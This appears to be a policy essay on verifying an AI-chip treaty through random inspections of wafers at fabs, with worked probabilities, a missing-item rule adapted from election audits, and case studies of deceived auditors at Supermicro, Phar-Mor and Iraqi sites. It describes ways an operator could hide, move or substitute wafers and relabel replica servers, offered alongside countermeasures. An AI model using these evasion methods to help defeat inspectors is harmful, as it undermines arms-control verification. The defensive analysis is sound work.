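The trials may overstate how much surprise an inspectorate can achieve by randomising its schedule, because none of the inspected parties had resources close to those of a state. In the Chilean trial, "unpredictable" meant that fish sellers could not spot a pattern in past visits, which were their only basis for guessing the next inspection date. Keeping a date from an intelligence service is much harder, since a government can also try to bribe an inspector or watch the airport.

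The stakes are also on a different scale. Zou's results suggest that people try harder to look compliant when the consequences of failure are worse, but we cannot extend those results from air quality penalties to a contest over AI. In the fish seller's formula, the government's profit b would be the military or economic value of the chips, and its fine F would be the other states' response, but nobody knows how large either would be. A state that valued the chips highly enough would cheat even if it expected inspectors to catch it eventually, especially if it needed only a few months' production.

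Most of the results are averages over many people or places. A fall of 19 percentage points in the share of Chilean stalls selling hake is useful to a fisheries service, which can be satisfied with fewer violations. But a treaty may cover fewer than 20 fabs, and its parties need to know whether one particular government will comply. The average response of fish sellers provides very little evidence about that.

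Researchers could measure the effects of surprise because mystery shoppers in Chile and satellites in the United States showed them what happened between inspections. Neither method would work for wafers, so if inspectors found no forbidden chips for five years, the other parties could not tell from those results alone whether surprise had deterred the operator or the operator had hidden the wafers.

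Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence at a cooperative fab. They could mark 100 harmless wafers as "forbidden" and ask a team of fab employees to hide them from inspectors. Before each exercise, they would draw lots to decide whether the team got no warning, an hour's warning or a day's. After a few dozen exercises, they would know roughly how much each amount of notice weakens an inspection. This would help them estimate how much time a government would need to hide wafers, but not whether it would take the risk.

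## How a fab operator can put wafers out of reach

A wafer in a fab is easier to hide than a product in most factories, because a fab is full of similar wafers that are often moving. Inspectors also depend on the operator's own software to find a particular wafer.

A large fab holds far more wafers than the 10,000 of the standard example. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing*, reported that one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month on the newest process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, puts manufacturing time at anything from about 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on the chip and on how long packaging and testing take. A month has about 4.35 weeks, so if each wafer spends 12 weeks in the fab, the plant has about

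20,000 × 12 / 4.35 ≈ 55,000

wafers in process, in some 2,200 carriers. A hundred forbidden wafers would be less than 0.2 per cent of these. Three hundred draws would find at least one of them 42 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need about 1,600 draws for a 95 per cent chance.

The whole company has many times more. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reports forecasts from unnamed sources of 180,000 wafers a month on TSMC's 3-nanometre process by early in the fourth quarter, and nearly 100,000 on its 2-nanometre process by the end of the year. At 12 weeks each, that comes to more than 700,000 wafers in process. The time per wafer has also risen by 14.8 per cent a year since 2020, a rate that doubles it in five years, according to *From Latency to Reaction* (2025) by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. The number of wafers in process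 therefore grows faster than production does.

### Where the wafers are

SMT2020, a simulated fab that researchers use to test scheduling methods, has 1,314 machines, and each of its products goes through 242 to 583 steps, according to *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025). *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis that uses records from a Bosch fab in Germany, finds that half of the products spent more than 70 per cent of their time in the fab waiting for a machine.

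Carriers wait in stockers (automated warehouses) or in buffers beside the overhead rails, where vehicles can pick them up directly. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2017 Winter Simulation Conference* describes these buffers as the modern arrangement. *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017) notes that fabs build stockers large enough to hold all the wafers in process, so an operator can hardly claim it had no room to store a carrier where inspectors could reach it.

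Moving a carrier takes minutes. Gu, Zhao and colleagues simulated a fab with 608 destinations and 100 to 200 vehicles hanging from ceiling rails (*Trajectory-Initialized Neural Double Q-Routing for Large-Scale Overhead Hoist Transport Systems*, 2026). A move took between two and seven minutes on average, depending on the traffic and the number of vehicles. The slowest 5 per cent took at least 4 minutes in the best conditions and at least 13 in the worst. Yin, Tu and colleagues found similar delays in logs from a real factory, though it makes display panels rather than chips (*Learning-Assisted Congestion-Aware Route Scheduling for Semiconductor Fab Material Control Systems*, 2026). One leg of a journey there took about two minutes on average. Half of the waits before a leg lasted nine seconds or less, and one in a hundred lasted more than 13 minutes.

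If every step requires one move, a wafer with 583 steps spends at most about 3 per cent of its 12 weeks on the rails. Fewer than 80 of the plant's 2,200 carriers would be travelling at any moment. An operator who said that a selected wafer had been in transit for two hours would need to explain why it was taking so long.

| Where a wafer may be | Why it is there | How inspectors can get it |
|---|---|---|
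| Stocker or overhead buffer | It is waiting for a machine | Call up the carrier, usually within minutes |
| Process machine | A step is under way | Guard the machine until the step ends |
| Overhead vehicle | It is on its way to a machine or to storage | Let the vehicle finish its journey |
| Sorter | The machine is rearranging wafers | Read the code on each wafer as it comes out |
| Rework | Staff are removing a faulty pattern to print it again | Take it as it is |
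| Engineering lot | Engineers are testing a process or design | Treat it like any other lot |
| Scrap | It is damaged | Take the wafer or its pieces |
| Outside contractor | Another firm carries out a step or the packaging | Inspect the contractor too |

A fab operator could plausibly label forbidden lots as engineering lots. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) describes fabs giving due dates to engineering lots even when they belong to no customer's order, so inspectors may have no customer to ask about them. An unfamiliar design would not stand out much either. According to TSMC's annual report, the company made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, and individual fabs do some of their own research.

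Some wafers leave the building unfinished for legitimate reasons. INFICON's *FabTime Cycle Time Management Newsletter* (2023), written for fab managers, discusses process steps done outside the fab. SEMI reports that semi-finished wafers have been piling up because packaging plants for AI processors cannot keep up. Every such stockpile needs to be on the list and accessible to inspectors.

### Who knows where a wafer is

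Two programs direct the carriers. The manufacturing execution system, the fab's main production software, sets the next step for each lot. The material control system turns this into a route and sends commands to the stockers and vehicles. The operator runs both programs, but according to Yin and colleagues, equipment from different makers reports its internal queues only in part, so even an honest operator lacks a complete view of them.

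A carrier's number doesn't identify the wafers inside it, because fabs move wafers between carriers and change their order. They sometimes do this on purpose to help trace faults, according to *Fab benefits from an efficient operator interface* (Akomer, 2024), a presentation for a maker of inspection machines. If five wafers in a lot turn out badly, and the records show that they sat next to one another at only one stage of production, engineers know to look for the fault there. Sorting machines shuffle the wafers and log each one's old and new slot. They recognise each wafer by a code that its supplier or the fab has scribed on it.

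A list that gives only each wafer's carrier and slot could therefore be out of date within an hour for innocent reasons. The committed list should identify each wafer by its scribed code and record its location in a separate entry that the operator updates.

The operator controls all of these records and can scribe codes itself, but hiding a lot is difficult because there are so many records. A single lot is recorded in the production software, in thousands of transport commands and sorter entries, and in the logs of the machines that carried out its several hundred steps. Inspectors can check these against one another, so to erase a lot, the operator would have to change all of them consistently. The software in Akomer's presentation lets staff mark dies as unfit "from anywhere in the world", so a freeze on wafer movements should also cover the records and any remote access to them.

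### Honest reasons to refuse

Some wafers cannot wait for an inspector. In certain machines, a robot must remove a wafer from the chamber as soon as processing ends, because the surface may otherwise oxidise or pick up contamination, according to *ReflecSched* (2025). Fabs also limit how long a wafer may wait between certain steps, and Yin and colleagues warn that exceeding these limits can reduce the yield, the share of chips that work. If inspectors hold a carrier of 25 wafers for two hours when only one hour remains on its limit, they could ruin all 25 to test one.

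A limit on how long wafers can wait between steps justifies releasing the rest of the carrier, but it is a poor reason to withhold the selected wafer. The laboratory will destroy that wafer anyway, and a thin film of oxide spoils a product without hiding its layout. Staff can remove the wafer at a sorter while inspectors watch, then send the other 24 to their next step. The treaty could require the operator to commit to the waiting limits for every step along with the wafer list, so that it can't invent a limit after seeing the selection.

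Stopping the vehicles is also expensive. In INFICON's *Cycle Time Improvement for 300mm Fabs*, the consultant Andy Beers says that blocking the overhead track for only a few minutes can create a backlog that takes hours of productivity to clear. Inspectors can limit the loss by releasing the carriers they do not need. In the standard example, 300 randomly chosen wafers come from about 213 of the 400 carriers. Once inspectors can see those carriers, the other 187 or so can move again.

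### Four ways to withhold a wafer

| What the operator does | Example | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Never lists the wafer | It leaves a lot out of the inspectors' copy of the records | Counts of blank wafers, machine logs and exit checks |
| Lists the wafer but keeps it unavailable | It says that the wafer is in rework whenever inspectors come | The missing-item rule, with a deadline |
| Moves the wafer between notice and access | It sends the carrier to a back room while inspectors are at the gate | Short notice, a freeze and cameras |
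| Substitutes another wafer | It puts the selected wafer's code on a permitted one | Images of each wafer and unbroken observation |

An operator could use the fab's automated transport system to send four forbidden lots to another room in about ten minutes, without anyone touching a carrier. In the busiest of Gu and colleagues' simulations, the vehicles completed some 4,000 moves an hour, so those four would be easy to miss. The commands would still be in the transport log. Inspectors should therefore copy the log for the hours before they arrived and look for lots sent somewhere their next processing step did not require.

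Substitution is harder to detect because the inspectors do receive a wafer with the right code. The image they take at selection can reveal a swap on the way to the laboratory, but to detect an earlier swap they need images from before the draw. According to Akomer, one machine on the market stores colour images of every wafer for years. If the operator had to publish a hash of each image when the machine took it, a substitute would need to match weeks of recorded defects as well as the code.

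An operator might get around this by making a permitted twin for each forbidden wafer and photographing only the twin. The forbidden wafer would then be unlisted, so only the countermeasures for unlisted wafers would reveal it.

### Drawing only from what the operator presents

Suppose that inspectors in the standard example ignore the list and draw 300 wafers from those the operator shows them. If the operator hides a share h of its forbidden wafers, then

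chance of detection ≈ 1 − 0.047^(1 − h)

where 0.047 is the chance of missing every forbidden wafer when the operator hides none of them.

| Forbidden wafers hidden | Forbidden wafers among those presented | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 50 | 78% |
| 90 | 10 | 26% |
| 99 | 1 | 3% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

Hiding the first 50 wafers lowers the chance of detection by 17 percentage points, and hiding the other 50 lowers it by another 78, so an operator has a strong incentive to hide all 100.

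The quality of the randomness doesn't affect these figures. If the operator hides all 100 forbidden wafers, the inspectors could test all 9,900 others without finding a forbidden one.

### Treating a missing wafer as a forbidden one

Election auditors have a similar problem with paper ballots. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly chosen ballots with the announced result, then count every ballot by hand unless the sample gives strong evidence that the announced winner won. They draw the sample from a manifest, which lists the containers and the number of ballots in each. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) addresses what to do when the manifest is wrong. For example, the draw might select ballot 17,256, which should be the 142nd ballot in the 89th container, when that container holds only 140 ballots.

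Their answer is to pretend that the auditors found the ballot that counts most strongly against the announced result, the "evil zombie" of the title. Auditors have to assume this only for ballots that the draw selects and nobody can find, not for every ballot that may be missing.

If the total is right, every ballot that the manifest overlooks in one container corresponds to an empty place in another. Moving the overlooked ballots into the empty places would make the manifest correct and give every ballot the right chance of selection. Treating an empty place as the worst possible ballot is never more lenient than reading the real ballot that would fill it, so the audit is at least as strict as it would have been with a perfect manifest.

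The missing-item rule applies the same idea to wafers. If all 100 forbidden wafers are on the committed list, a draw of 300 from the full list selects at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. The operator must then either produce it, which exposes the violation, or fail to produce it, which is another violation. Hiding 50, 90 or all 100 of the forbidden wafers no longer lowers the chance of catching a violation. The operator has to bring the selected wafers, so the inspectors do not have to search for them.

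However, a missing wafer has more serious consequences than a missing ballot. In an election, the worst-case assumption adds some work, and a full hand count can settle any remaining doubt. *MERGE* (2024), a proposal for voting in person at remote locations, makes this assumption even though ballots may often arrive late or get lost in the post. Under a treaty, each missing wafer could start an international dispute that no full count would settle.

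### Wafers on no list

The rule for ballots works only if auditors know an upper limit on the number of ballots. Suppose the manifest lists 22,371 ballots but the true total could be as high as 24,000. Auditors then draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and treat any number above 22,371 as a worst-case ballot. If the limit is unknown or very loose, the method does not help, and Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could.

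A wafer list has no such limit, and the missing-item rule is never triggered by wafers that the operator has left off the list. The limit has to come from another source, such as a count of the blank wafers that suppliers have delivered. Suppose this count shows that 10,100 wafers should be in process, but the operator has listed only 10,000. Inspectors could add 100 empty lines to the list, and 300 draws would then hit at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. The gap between the two totals is already evidence, though, so they would hardly need to draw. Bañuelos and Stark likewise advise a careful investigation in elections whenever the missing ballots could change the result.

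Counting blank wafers will not reveal small violations. A plant that starts 20,000 wafers a month also breaks some and uses others to test its machines, and an error of 0.5 per cent in the count could hide 100 forbidden wafers every month.

Machine records are more precise because inspectors can match them to individual wafers. According to *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools*, a wafer normally goes through photolithography, which prints the pattern for a layer, 20 to 30 times. A hundred unlisted wafers would therefore leave records of 2,000 to 3,000 printing runs that match no listed wafer. The operator could falsify these records, so inspectors would want their own instruments on the printing machines.

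Exit checks give inspectors another chance to find a forbidden wafer. The wafer is of little use until a packaging plant turns it into processors, so the operator eventually has to move it out of the building.

Inspectors can also look for unlisted wafers inside listed carriers. Suppose each listed carrier contains 24 listed wafers, and the operator hides a forbidden wafer in the last slot of 100 carriers. The draw can never select these extra wafers, but inspectors will open about half of all the carriers to reach the wafers it does select. If they count the wafers in each carrier they open, they are practically certain to find an extra. This check would miss four carriers full of unlisted wafers, because none of those wafers can be selected and inspectors would have no reason to open the carriers.

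### A fair deadline

Suppose that 2 per cent of the listed wafers are out of reach at any moment for innocent reasons, such as a long furnace run or a broken machine. A draw of 300 wafers will include six of these on average, and 99.8 per cent of draws will include at least one. If the operator had to produce every drawn wafer immediately, nearly every inspection of an honest fab would end in an accusation.

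Forgiving a fixed number of missing wafers would be a poor solution. If the treaty allowed up to ten, an honest operator with the usual 200 unavailable wafers would exceed the limit in about 4 per cent of inspections. A cheat who hid 100 forbidden wafers on top of those 200 would exceed it in only about 29 per cent. A more careful cheat would keep the total at 200 by passing off the forbidden wafers as half of the usual unavailable ones, and would then exceed the limit no more often than an honest operator.

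A better rule forgives none but allows time, in two stages:

1. Within about 15 minutes of the draw, the operator states where each selected wafer is. Inspectors collect the ones they can reach and seal or guard the places that hold the others.
2. The operator hands over the remaining wafers by a later deadline, straight from the guarded places.

In the first stage, the operator must commit to a location for the wafer. If the operator names a furnace but the wafer is in a hidden room, the furnace will finish its run under guard and the wafer will not come out. The team must be able to guard several places at once, six on average and no more than 11 in about 98 per cent of inspections.

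The later deadline depends on how quickly wafers become available. Suppose that half of those still out of reach come free every four hours, an assumption that the parties could replace with measurements from a cooperative fab. For an honest operator with 14 inspections a year, the results would be:

| Deadline | Selected wafers still missing, on average | Inspections that end in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
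| Immediately | 6 | Nearly all |
| 8 hours | 1.5 | About 11 a year |
| 24 hours | 0.09 | About 1 a year |
| 36 hours | 0.01 | About 1 in 6 years |
| 48 hours | 0.001 | About 1 in 50 years |

On these assumptions, 36 to 48 hours would be fair. A deadline this long is safe only if the seals and guards are reliable, because an unwatched operator could easily find a substitute in two days.

Two kinds of delay need separate rules. Repairs to a broken machine may take longer than 48 hours, so the deadline should pause for as long as the inspectors' seal on the machine stays intact. The team cannot see wafers at a contractor, so the treaty could provide for a second team to visit the contractor at the same time, or require the operator to offer every lot for selection before it leaves the fab.

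The sorters may also cause delays. The machine in Akomer's presentation handles about 3,000 wafers a day. Scanning all the wafers in the 213 carriers concerned would take one such machine nearly two days, or four of them about 11 hours. An operator with too few sorters could miss the deadline unintentionally, or miss it deliberately and claim otherwise, so the parties should check the fab's sorting capacity before they agree on a deadline.

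### Calling in AI chips by serial number

No fab is known to have tried such a rule, but Avellar and Grunewald propose something similar for exported AI chips in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They call it a random return request:

1. The American export control agency keeps a register of chips and their owners.
2. The agency or an approved auditor picks serial numbers at random.
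3. The owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send each selected chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, preferably with a well-known courier so that it is harder to post the chip from the wrong country.
4. Staff check the chip against the records and return it.

A late or missing chip, or signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or an on-site inspection. This response is milder than the missing-item rule, which would treat the failure itself as a violation.

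The request tests only whether the owner can still reach the chip, and no inspector has to travel. If smugglers had taken 100 of 10,000 registered chips abroad, the chances would be the same as in the standard example, and the agency could spread its 300 requests over a year at about six a week. The deadline is not very tight, because a courier could fly a chip from China to Singapore in an afternoon. But each time a smuggled chip was requested, the smuggler would have to take it out of a working computer and get it across the border unnoticed.

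Honest failures should be rarer with chips in computing centres than with wafers in a fab. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American computing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. If the register took a month to record each replacement, a round of 300 requests would include a chip that had already been replaced only about one time in nine, whereas a draw of 300 wafers would include six unreachable ones on average. The agency could also lend owners a spare chip while theirs was away, which would remove one more excuse for not handing it over.

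The proposal is less useful against substitution. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could move a serial number to another chip or send in a replica, a trick that smugglers have allegedly used with dummy servers. AI chips have a good defence, because each advanced chip contains a unique cryptographic key that staff can check by switching the chip on. An unfinished wafer has no working chips, so staff can't check it this way. If a fab operator had 48 hours to send a selected wafer, its arrival would show only that the operator could find a wafer and scribe the right code on it.

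Return requests could still work for finished wafers, whose surface no longer changes. During a visit, inspectors could photograph several hundred wafers in the store and leave them there. A few days later, they could ask for 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare each one with its photograph. This would show whether the operator was keeping to the hold time, and it would cost some postage instead of a second visit.

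## Cases of staged or removed goods

No fab operator is known to have hidden wafers from treaty inspectors, but people have deceived other inspectors and auditors in similar ways. American prosecutors allege that smugglers of AI servers substituted replicas for the real ones. Auditors told the managers of Phar-Mor, a drugstore chain, which few stores they would visit to count stock, and the managers prepared those stores. Iraq drove equipment away while its soldiers kept nuclear inspectors outside the site.

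### Replica servers in a warehouse

Exporting advanced AI chips from the United States to China requires a licence. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to evade this rule: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro); Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. It allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

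Supermicro's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased. They held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), but Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. The buyer also produced false leases to suggest that it had room for all the servers. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, describes three checks, as prosecutors present them:

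1. In late 2024 Chang arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor to carry out the inspection.
2. For a stricter audit in August 2025, Sun and Chang filled the buyer's warehouses with non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun planned for about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance employee was off site, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense. Sun reported to Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses.
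3. In December 2025 an officer from the Department of Commerce came to check on the exported servers. Sun and another broker had unpacked some of the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial numbers, and packed them up again. Sun then introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm.

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) gives his sentencing date as September 2027. Sun's plea does not prove every detail of the indictment, and it does not bind the other two men. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November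 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang had not appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty. Supermicro is not a defendant, and *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a board-led investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

The Department of Justice's announcement does not explain what started the investigation, or whether the officer noticed in December that the goods were replicas. The evidence it describes is surveillance footage of the relabelling and messages between the men.

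If the allegations are true, a better random draw would have made no difference in August, because every unit it could have selected was a replica. An auditor would have learned no more from reading all 2,107 labels than from reading ten, but trying to switch on a single server would have exposed the fraud.

Once auditors can recognise a replica, a cheat has to mix in genuine servers, and random selection becomes useful:

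| Share of the 2,107 units that are replicas | Units to switch on for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| Half | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | About 280 |

The buyer must not choose which units to switch on, because it would choose genuine ones.

A surprise visit could have helped before August, since staging the warehouses took so many people. It would have helped less in December, when the replicas already existed. The relabelling suggests that the replicas still needed some work, perhaps because the officer was coming to see particular servers. Naming the serial numbers only on arrival would have left no time to relabel, unless every diverted server already had its own labelled replica.

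Wafers are harder to check than servers because an unfinished wafer cannot be switched on. A laboratory that fails to recognise half of the forbidden wafers it receives weakens an inspection as much as an operator who hides half of them. In the standard example, either failure lowers the chance of detection from 95 to 78 per cent. Inspectors could make up for this by drawing more wafers, but only if the laboratory's mistakes are independent of one another, and a forgery method that fools the laboratory once will probably fool it every time.

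The two company audits, if conducted as alleged, show that a sound random draw is useless when the person who should carry it out is friendly to the operator or absent. A wafer treaty could require inspectors from two rival states to handle every selected wafer together, so that an operator would have to win over both.

### Four stores at Phar-Mor

Phar-Mor was a discount drugstore chain based in Youngstown, Ohio. *How to Steal $500 Million* (Gilmore, Judge and Solman, 1994), a television documentary, includes interviews with several of the people who falsified the company's accounts. At one point, to hide a $12 million loss from the auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, Phar-Mor's accountants divided the loss among 129 stores and overstated the value of each store's stock by about $93,000.

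Coopers checked the stock in only four stores and told Phar-Mor months in advance which four. According to the Financial Accounting Blog (2004), Phar-Mor's executives made sure that those stores were fully stocked. The four made up between 1 and 3 per cent of the chain, which had 129 stores according to the documentary and 300 according to the blog. Both figures could be right for different years, because the chain was growing quickly and eventually reached 300 stores.

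The fraud came to light in 1992 through a company cheque, not a stock count. Phar-Mor's president, Mickey Monus, had been using company money to support a basketball league. A travel agent who received one of the cheques showed it to her landlord, a Phar-Mor investor, who took it to the chief executive. The company's accounting manager then showed Coopers what it had missed in four years of audits. Phar-Mor needed about half a billion dollars to erase its losses.

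A random draw would have helped greatly here. Suppose the company had prepared four of its 129 stores and the other 125 were short of stock. If the auditors had drawn four stores at random and arrived without warning, the chance of drawing exactly the four prepared ones would have been about 1 in 11 million. Even a single store drawn at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of being unprepared.

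Phar-Mor might have adapted by hiding the whole loss in ten stores. Four random visits would then have had only a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. But the company would have had to report $1.2 million of imaginary stock at each of the ten, which is much harder to explain than $93,000 per store. It would also have had to submit its figures before the draw, as with a wafer list.

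Counting the stock would not have exposed everything, because some of the false value was in the prices. In the documentary's example, the company values a six-pack of cola at $2.30 when it sells for $1.98. An auditor who counts the six-packs will find the right number and will notice the problem only by comparing the price with other records. Coopers accepted the stock figures even though Phar-Mor's finance chief could not support them with documents.

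In February 1996 a jury found Coopers liable to investors for failing to uncover the fraud (Roanoke Times, *Jury Rules Against Phar-Mor Accountants*, 1996). The judge upheld most of the verdict, finding sufficient evidence that the firm had acted recklessly and would have discovered the fraud if it had followed accepted auditing standards (Ziegler, *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand*, 1996). Coopers blamed the senior managers who had set out to deceive it. The ruling covers the audits as a whole, so it does not establish how much harm the advance notice alone caused.

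Phar-Mor's auditors told the company months in advance which four stores they would visit, which gave it time to stock them. A fab operator needs only minutes to move a few lots, so inspectors who name the lots they want when they arrive at the gate could also give too much warning.

### Trucks leaving an Iraqi base

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear activities and sent IAEA inspectors to check. Iraq first replied that it had nothing relevant to declare, then listed some materials and facilities. The first inspection went fairly well. IAEA (1992) reports that Iraqi staff readily showed the inspectors where they had buried highly enriched uranium to protect it from bombing.

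The second inspection began in June. The dates below come mainly from IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), a chronology that the agency's director general prepared for its member states:

- **22 June.** The inspectors arrived in Baghdad and told the foreign minister that they would name a site at seven the next morning, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).
- **23 and 25 June.** Iraqi authorities refused to let them into the Abu Ghraib army barracks.
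- **26 June.** Iraq granted access, as the United Nations' *Field Coverage* records, but the equipment was no longer there.
- **28 June.** Iraq refused access to a second site, at Falluja. The inspectors photographed loaded trucks as they drove away, while soldiers fired into the air.
- **7 July.** Iraq admitted to a large secret programme for enriching uranium.
- **18 July.** The IAEA's board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

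At both sites the chief inspector had ordered that nothing should move until the inspection was over. Iraq removed the material anyway.

Iraq knew on 22 June that an inspection was coming, but the inspectors had not yet told it where. After they named the barracks, Iraq had three more days to act, so keeping the choice secret achieved very little.

Picking a site at random from a list of Iraqi army bases would probably have made matters worse, because it would most likely have sent the inspectors somewhere else. Intelligence had led them to the right place. A United Nations record of a Security Council meeting that month includes a statement that some of the equipment had moved to Abu Ghraib and that the inspectors had been fully briefed. They lacked control of the exits and any means of enforcing the freeze.

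The removal still failed to keep the programme secret. The equipment filled trucks, which the inspectors could see and photograph from outside, and the next inspection team recovered parts that the Iraqi military had scattered and partly destroyed. The same might not happen at a fab, because wafers would be much easier to carry out unnoticed or destroy.

Iraq was also under unusual pressure to confess. It had just lost a war, was under sanctions, and the ceasefire depended on its cooperation with the inspectors. A powerful state with a fab might instead wait for the dispute to pass.

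An incident in March 1996 is a closer match for wafers, because it involved documents, which are also easy to carry. According to the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, Iraq barred inspectors from a site where they suspected it kept military documents. Iraq let them in a day later, and they reported that all the important documents were gone. The Security Council expressed "growing concern" and demanded that Iraq comply. Under the missing-item rule, such a loss would itself be a violation, but the treaty's parties would have to agree in advance on a response stronger than an expression of concern.

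### Schemes that nobody discovered

We know about these three cases because the deception eventually failed. Successful deceptions leave no indictment or court ruling, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often inspectors are fooled. Three exposed schemes could mean that inspectors caught all of three attempts, or 1 per cent of 300.

The known cases may also make cheating look clumsier than it usually is. Staging the August audit allegedly took about 100 people, and any of them could have talked. Phar-Mor's managers involved junior accountants who became frightened, and one of them secretly taped a meeting with Monus. A government could use fewer people, choose them more carefully and threaten them with prison. On the other hand, the known cases don't show how often inspections deter cheating, because operators who decide not to cheat for fear of an inspection leave no record of that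 decision.

Checks had produced reassuring results before the deception came to light. Coopers approved Phar-Mor's accounts year after year and declared a record profit for 1989. Supermicro's board commissioned an investigation in 2024 after its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, reports that the investigators examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Prosecutors date part of the alleged scheme to the same year. The investigators examined those 11 because Ernst & Young had noted them, so even an accurate finding about them was little evidence about the company's other sales.
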